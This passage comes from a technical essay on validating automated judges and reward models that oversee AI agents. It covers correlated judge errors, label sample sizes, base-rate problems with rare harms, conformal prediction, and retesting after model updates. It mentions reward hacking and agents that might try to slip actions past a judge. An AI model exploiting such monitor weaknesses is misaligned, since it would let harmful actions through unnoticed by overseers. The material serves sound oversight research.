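This separates unfamiliar pairs from pairs whose answers are almost equally good. When the answers are that close, the score is near zero however familiar the pair is, and a stronger judge may not help. Xu and colleagues therefore use u instead of confidence to choose which pairs to send to DeepSeek-R1. They compared this with sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs.

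| Benchmark | Share sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Random pairs | Most uncertain pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 87.5% | 89.2% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 88.2% | 90.6% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 89.1% | 91.6% |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 70.0% | 71.6% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 73.5% | 76.6% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 77.1% | 81.9% |

Without routing, the reward model scored 87.3% on RewardBench and 68.0% on RM-Bench. DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. DeepSeek-R1 took longer on the uncertain pairs, so the same number of calls took more time when the router chose the pairs than when they were chosen at random. Even at equal running time, the router was more accurate on RewardBench. In about 540 seconds, it reached 90.6% accuracy by sending 24.1% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1, while random selection reached 89.1% by sending 42.5%.

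Routing by uncertainty also seemed to help when the scores were used to train a policy, but the differences were small. With about 18% of pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1, the policy's win rate on one benchmark was 29.8%, compared with 28.5% with random routing and 28.1% with no routing.

These tests used English text from other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs. Average uncertainty was higher on that text than on the training data, but the tests don't show how the uncertainty score behaves with pictures or sound. If an encoder places screenshots far from all the training pairs, the router will send every pair to the stronger judge and save nothing. If it places them close to essays, the router may send almost none, even where the reward model judges screenshots by the wrong standard.

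A related weakness appears in the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style and the reward model scored 44.9%. Sending the most uncertain 44.1% of all RM-Bench pairs to DeepSeek-R1 raised this to 65.3%, well below DeepSeek-R1's own 78.9%, so many of the remaining errors were on pairs with lower estimated uncertainty. Other uncertainty measures are not consistently reliable either. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) reports that existing methods generally beat random selection, but by amounts that vary between datasets.

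### Judges that are wrong together

Developers can also measure uncertainty by checking whether several judges agree, and trust a verdict when they do. This works poorly if the judges share a base model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested this by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 that differed only in their random seed. Each copy was then fine-tuned five times on the same preferences, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size.

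The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But when one of them picked the best of several answers, models from the same pretraining run rated its choice much more highly than models from other runs did. Pretraining determines which features are easiest to use, so fine-tuning the same base model again tends to produce a second judge with the same blind spots, and its agreement with the first adds little evidence.

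Groups of five judges from different pretraining runs worked better than groups from one run, and both worked better than a single judge. But in both kinds of group, all the members shared some errors. In one example, every judge in a group that wasn't diverse enough gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Separate pretraining can't remove a bias that all the judges learn from the same human comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that adding judges brings the trained model closer to the best achievable one if the judges' errors are unbiased, but notes that judges from one base model may converge on the same flawed preferences.

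The effective number of independent judges gives a rough measure of this problem. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. At this correlation, adding more judges could not raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. But Kohli found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap,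 and the nine judges were also equivalent to about two independent ones on RewardBench's preference pairs.

More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 text comparisons. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Two such judges, each wrong on 8% of pairs, would both be wrong on about 5%, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

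Judges from different families sometimes make less correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, reports an error correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found a similar difference on one preference dataset but not on another. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three judges from different providers. Greater independence therefore doesn't always produce a better verdict.

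These correlations come from text, where every judge had the full material. In a new modality, judges can also share a captioning model, a speech recogniser or an image encoder. If a caption leaves out the colour of the kayaker's jacket, judges from ten companies can all read that caption and confidently choose the same wrong colour.

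## The evidence to require before a judge is used for oversight

All the label-free estimates in the previous section can miss a change in what people want. A developer therefore needs human verdicts from the new modality before relying on a judge there. A small random sample may be enough if the judge only picks the best of several answers. If the judge approves an agent's actions while nobody is watching, the developer needs all the evidence in the table, where each row adds to the ones above it.

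| Evidence | What it rules out | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels on a random sample from the new setting | A judge that does little better than guessing there, or that follows the wrong standard | Official guidance |
| Tests with the new input removed or changed | Correct verdicts that come only from wording or another shortcut | Inferred from experiments |
| Confidence checked against labels from the new setting | Confidence the judge hasn't earned | Official guidance, except that the need for new labels is inferred from theory |
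| Labels on hard outputs and on outputs the judge helped select | Flaws that are rare in a random sample but common in high-scoring outputs | Inferred from experiments |
| New labels when the overseen model changes | Evidence that is out of date | Mostly inferred; official guidance mentions periodic human review |

### What official guidance asks for

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is made up of nine countries and the European Union. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), it advises outside evaluators to validate automated scoring "against human judgements on a representative sample", check the grader for bias and calibration, and make test conditions resemble real use.

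This guidance is best practice, not a legal duty, and mainly concerns tests of what a model can do. It does not cover tests of agents, although the Network notes that many of the same practices apply to them. Its advice on validation does not specify a sample size or an acceptable error rate.

The Network points out that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to show that a model evaluation is sound in itself, that its results carry over to real conditions, and that others can reproduce it. It would be hard to meet that standard with an untested judge, but this is an inference from the Code's general wording. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments on it until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI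 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices in the draft are voluntary. None of these provisions explicitly requires a company to validate a judge that approves actions in a live system.

### Human labels from the new setting

Suppose people label 29 randomly chosen items and the judge agrees with every label. If the true rate of disagreement were 10%, the chance of complete agreement would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the judge disagrees with people on fewer than 10% of such items. Establishing a lower limit would require more labels.

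| Limit on disagreement | Labels needed with no disagreements | Labels needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Requiring a judge to match all of just 29 labels would expose one as bad as the text reward model that got 38.9% of image questions right, but good judges can easily fail this test too. A judge that is wrong 5% of the time would get all 29 right only 23% of the time. If 6% of the labels are wrong, as the disagreement between two experts on web agents suggested, even a perfect judge would match all 29 only 17% of the time. People should therefore recheck the disagreements and some of the agreements before deciding that the judge has failed.

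The calculation also requires the items to be a random sample of what the judge will score, so labels on runs that users reported, or on an existing benchmark, don't support the same conclusion.

A judge can have a high agreement rate and still be useless. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language model judges on about 541,000 judgments in *Reliability without Validity*. They conclude that raw agreement overstates how well a judge can tell good outputs from bad ones, because it doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

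The problem is worst when the judge has to find something rare. Suppose 1 in 200 of an agent's actions is harmful, and a judge catches 90% of these but also raises an alarm on 5% of harmless actions. Out of 10,000 actions, the results would be:

| | Alarm | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Harmless actions | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |

Only 45 of about 543 alarms, or 8%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%. This judge agrees with people on 95% of actions, while a judge that approves everything agrees with them on 99.5%. An overseer therefore needs to know separately what share of harmful actions the judge catches and what share of harmless actions it flags.

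A random sample measures false alarms well, but contains too few harmful actions to measure what share of them the judge catches. Showing that the judge catches more than 90% would take at least 29 harmful actions, with none missed, and finding that many at random would take about 5,800 labels. Developers will usually have to create harmful examples on purpose, but those may be more obvious than real ones, so catching them all would show only that the judge catches harm of that kind.

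### Whether the judge uses the new input

A judge can be right on a random sample by relying on a cue that won't stay reliable, such as the wording of the answers. The input-removal and counterfactual tests described earlier can expose such shortcuts. No official document cited here requires these tests, but the experiments on images and speech are good reasons to include them.

An input-removal test would miss some mistakes. *Omni-RewardBench* (Chan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models as judges on 1,375 pairs of answers to questions that combine text, sound and pictures or video. Jin and colleagues published a different benchmark with the same name in 2025.

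In one example, Qwen-Omni-7B has to judge whether the water in a recording makes a sound. Splashing is audible throughout, but the video shows no splashes, and the model prefers the answer "no". Removing the sound would probably not change this verdict, so that test would reveal that the judge isn't using the sound. In another example, a video shows a man and a puppy at the beach, and the soundtrack has waves and a woman's voice. Gemini 2.5 Flash identifies everything correctly but concludes that the sound and video don't match, overlooking that the woman could be off camera. Here the judge uses both inputs but combines them badly, which only labelled examples that require both would reveal.

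The developer also needs to test the judge in the format it will use in practice. Qwen-Omni-7B was right on 74.0% of pairs when it compared two answers, but on only 54.8% when it scored each answer separately. Part of the drop may come from ties, since equal scores counted as errors.

### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

A developer who wants to know how often an agent succeeds can measure the judge's mistakes and correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from medical testing:

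true success rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real successes that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of real failures that it rejects. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 90% of successes and 40% of failures. If it passes 70% of all runs, the true success rate is (0.7 − 0.4) / (0.9 − 0.4), or 60%. In 100 runs, it would pass 54 of the 60 successes and 16 of the 40 failures, for a total of 70.

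Without the correction, this judge also makes agents look more alike than they are. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time would get a pass rate of 75%, only 5 points above the pass rate of the agent that succeeds 60% of the time.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If the specificity in the new setting is 0.5, the same 70% pass rate means a true success rate of 0.2 / 0.4, or 50%. Lee and colleagues prove that their method stays accurate when the success rate changes between the labelled data and the new data, which is an advantage over several alternatives. But they assume that the judge's error rates stay the same because the developer uses the same judge and prompt, and there is good reason to doubt that assumption in a new modality.

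Error rates can differ a lot even within one modality. In the study of the Universal Verifier, an older judge running on GPT-5.2 accepted 10% of failed web runs in one set and 28% in another. It rejected 44% of successful runs in the first set and 18% in the second. In the second set, 16% of all runs had succeeded, but the judge passed about 37%. Correcting that pass rate with the error rates from the first set would give an estimate of 58%, which is much further from the true rate than the uncorrected figure. Different people labelled the two sets, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer who borrowed the first set's error rates would still have got the wrong estimate.

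Measuring the error rates on the target can take hundreds of labels. With 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, the estimate of 60% in the first example has a margin of error of about 11 points, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take almost 900 labels. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but this is partly because the corrected success rate is zero and the interval can't extend below it.

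With 200 human labels and no judge, the margin would be only about 7 points. Lee and colleagues calculate that if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise than one from the human labels alone. At 90%, the judge improves precision when the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes between chatbots was accurate enough to help, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A weaker judge may still be useful if the developer can reuse its measured error rates on many later batches, which is reasonable only while those rates stay the same.

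### Accepting only confident verdicts

An overseer can't tell from an average success rate which verdicts to trust. Selective evaluation accepts a verdict only when the judge's confidence is above a threshold, and passes the rest to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold to guarantee a level of agreement with people.

The method needs a set of human labels, usually 500. It starts with a very high threshold for accepting the judge's verdicts and lowers it step by step. At each step, it calculates an upper limit on the rate at which accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels, and it keeps the last threshold before that limit exceeds the target. Suppose the target is 10% and the developer wants 90% confidence. At one threshold, the judge accepts 200 items and gets 12 wrong. The observed error is 6% and the upper limit is 8.8%,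 so the threshold can go lower. At the next, it accepts 300 and gets 27 wrong. The observed error is 9%, but the upper limit is 11.5%, so the method keeps the previous threshold.

Jung and colleagues tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, with a target of 85% agreement. They divided the data at random 1,000 times and counted how often the accepted verdicts met the target.

| Method | Verdicts accepted | Trials that met the target |
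|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, all verdicts | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4, when its confidence is at least 85% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold set by observed error alone | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Selective evaluation with three judges | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking GPT-4's confidence at face value almost never met the target. Using labels but ignoring sampling error met it about half the time. The full method met it in about 90% of trials, which was the intended rate. This method tried two cheaper judges first and sent only the hardest comparisons to GPT-4. It also measured confidence better, by prompting a judge several times with different examples of human preferences and averaging the results.

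*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) has an uncertain judge of factual answers search the web and try again, abstaining only if it is still unsure. A judge of an agent's actions could similarly inspect files and settings before it calls a person. Trying many pairs of thresholds and keeping the best one weakens the guarantee, so the paper also reports a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

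These guarantees cover average agreement, which is not enough when harm is rare. An overseer needs a separate limit on the share of harmful actions that the judge approves.

The guarantees also depend on the labelled items and the later items coming from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating the method on answers from some chatbots and testing it on answers from others, and it still met its targets more than 90% of the time. This is encouraging for a change of model, but both sets contained text conversations, so the result is little evidence that a threshold fitted on essays would work on screenshots.

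### Conformal prediction when the data change

Conformal prediction returns every verdict that the calibration data can't rule out. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) uses a standard version for judges that compare pairs. For each labelled pair, the score is 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the human choice. With 99 labelled pairs and a 90% target, the cutoff is the 90th smallest score.

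Suppose that cutoff is 0.7. If the judge gives A 80% and B 20%, A's score is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, so the result is A alone. If it gives them 60% and 40%, both scores are below the cutoff, so the result is "A or B" and a person has to decide. The result will include the human choice at least 90% of the time on average if new pairs resemble the labelled ones.

A result of "A or B" can't be wrong, so this guarantee is weaker for single verdicts. If half of the results are "A or B", the 90% target allows 20% of the single verdicts to be wrong.

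*CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) extends the method to cases where the mix of tasks changes, such as when a judge receives more questions of one type than before. It gives more weight to labelled items from groups that have become more common, and widens the results to allow for uncertainty about the new mix. The table shows averages over 336 moves between text tasks, with a 90% target. Each result contains "correct", "incorrect" or both. The last column follows from the other two if no result was empty.

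| Method | Results that include the right label | Average number of labels | Single labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 88.2% | 1.61 | about 30% |
| CS-WCP, no target labels | 96.2% | 1.87 | about 29% |
| Simpler weighting, tuned with 60 target labels | 98.4% | 1.92 | about 20% |

CS-WCP reached the target by returning both labels more often, but its single labels were hardly more reliable than before. Using 60 labels from the new task helped more, although that version gave a single label on only about 8% of items.

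Shihab and Afrin also prove that without target labels, no useful guarantee is possible if the right verdicts can change arbitrarily. A method that promises 90% coverage in every such case must return at least 1.8 of the two labels on average. It could give a single label on at most 20% of items, and in the worst case those labels would be no more accurate than coin tosses.

Another approach is to refuse to certify a judge when the evidence is too weak. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) consider an operator who wants a system to answer at least a certain share of questions, with at most a certain share of those answers wrong. Without the first requirement, a system could keep its error rate low by answering almost nothing. Their method certifies that the system meets both targets or refuses to certify it. It checks the error rate with labelled source data and the share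 answered with unlabelled target data. The system has to beat its targets by a margin that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so halving the margin takes about four times as many examples of each kind.

Liu and colleagues tested the method in 1,024 simulated settings. It certified 583 of them when given the exact change in the mix of inputs, but only 8 when it had to estimate that change. It never certified a system that failed to meet its guarantees, while a simpler method that treated its estimates as exact made significant errors in 662 settings. On real data, the method did not certify a move from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news.

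That move was between two kinds of English text. The method also assumes covariate shift and a limit on how much more common any input can become, which rules out a move from essays to screenshots. The proofs and these tests both support requiring that the labels used to set a confidence threshold come from the new modality.

### Hard outputs and outputs the judge helped select

Random samples and benchmarks mostly contain ordinary outputs. Chan and colleagues tested whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness by having judges from different levels of their ranking choose the best of 16 answers from MiniCPM-o-2.6. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.94 with the results on OmniBench, which had supplied some of the benchmark's questions, and at 0.72 with the results on DailyOmni, an unfamiliar dataset. Squaring these correlations shows that benchmark scores accounted for about 88% of the variation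 between judges on OmniBench but only 52% on DailyOmni.

A correlation based on few judges is also imprecise. With eight judges, a measured correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a true value from about 0.03 to 0.94. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the benchmark ranks judges correctly, not that the best one is good enough.

The benchmark probably leaves out many difficult cases. Chan and colleagues had models rate each answer and removed answers whose ratings varied too much. This made the labels more reliable, but the answers judges disagree on are often the ones an overseer most needs to know about. A developer could instead collect pairs that several judges disagree on and have people label those separately.

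Human labels on the outputs a judge selects are even more important, because selection concentrates the judge's mistakes. In the earlier example of reward hacking, 1% of a generator's images were glossy portraits that the judge badly overrated. A check of 29 random images would miss them all 75% of the time. When the judge picks the best of 16 images, about 15% of its picks are glossy portraits, so a check of 29 picks would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

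If the overseen model trains against the judge, people should also label outputs from late in training, because the judge's scores can rise without the outputs improving. This happened with the judge of generated images that was trained on 5 million votes. If an agent might try to get past its overseer, people or other agents should search for harmful actions that the judge approves. A judge that passes this test may still have weaknesses that a stronger agent would find.

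### Retesting when the overseen model changes

These measurements describe how the judge performs on one system's outputs at one time. A new version of the overseen model can make different mistakes or describe its work more persuasively. Changing the judge's prompt, captioning model or input format can also alter its error rates.

Some training methods already try to adjust for such changes. *Range-GRPO* (Lee, Noh and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model with a judge that gives each answer a range of possible scores. As the model learns, its answers become less like the labelled ones used to set those ranges, so at every training step the method generates new answers and recalculates the weight of each labelled answer.

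This method tracks changes in the answers but keeps the same labels. It assumes that answers the judge rates the same are still about equally good. A model that learns to fool the judge would break this assumption, so for oversight it is safer to have people label a fresh sample after each significant update.

Repeated tests also give a bad judge more chances to pass by luck. If a developer runs 20 independent tests at 95% confidence on a judge that is only just bad enough that it should fail, the chance that it passes at least one is 64%. Keeping the total risk below 5% would require 57 labels without a disagreement in each test, instead of 29.

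Between updates, people can check a random sample of the actions the judge approved. If 2% of approvals suddenly become harmful, a weekly check of 100 has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the chance is under 10%, so checks of this size are poor at finding rare failures.

### Whether the labels cost too much

The main objection to these requirements is that developers use automated judges because human labels are expensive. There is some evidence that judges can replace people. Researchers at RAND found that their best automated grader did as well as a small pilot group of non-experts and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. But they measured the grader's errors against expert judgments, which somebody still had to collect.

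The time needed for validation depends on what the developer wants to show. If one label takes 10 minutes, 29 labels take about 5 hours and 299 take about 50. A company that can afford to run an agent for thousands of users can afford either. But finding 29 harmful actions by checking 5,800 randomly chosen ones would take almost 1,000 hours. The objection is serious in that case, and the practical answer is to create harmful examples and accept that they don't fully represent real ones.

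Statistical methods can produce more accurate estimates from the same number of human labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts to estimate a model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together. The method uses the human labels to rule out implausible error rates. It reduced the mean squared error by up to 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced it by up to 30%, roughly what 40% more human labels would achieve. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. In exchange, the estimates are somewhat biased. The method also assumes that the human labels and the judge's verdicts concern outputs from the same model.

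Labels can also make weak judges useful. Li shows that if judges make independent errors, one that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70%, because the developer can reverse its votes. Without labels from the new modality, the developer wouldn't know which votes to reverse. On four text benchmarks, combining and calibrating every available judge gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate. Even the smallest benchmark provided 175 labelled pairs for this.

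If even a small sample is too expensive, the developer can still use the judge to decide which actions people review first. A bad ranking wastes some of the reviewers' time, and they may miss harmful actions lower on the list. But the judge cannot approve an action by itself, so its untested confidence does not replace a person's decision.
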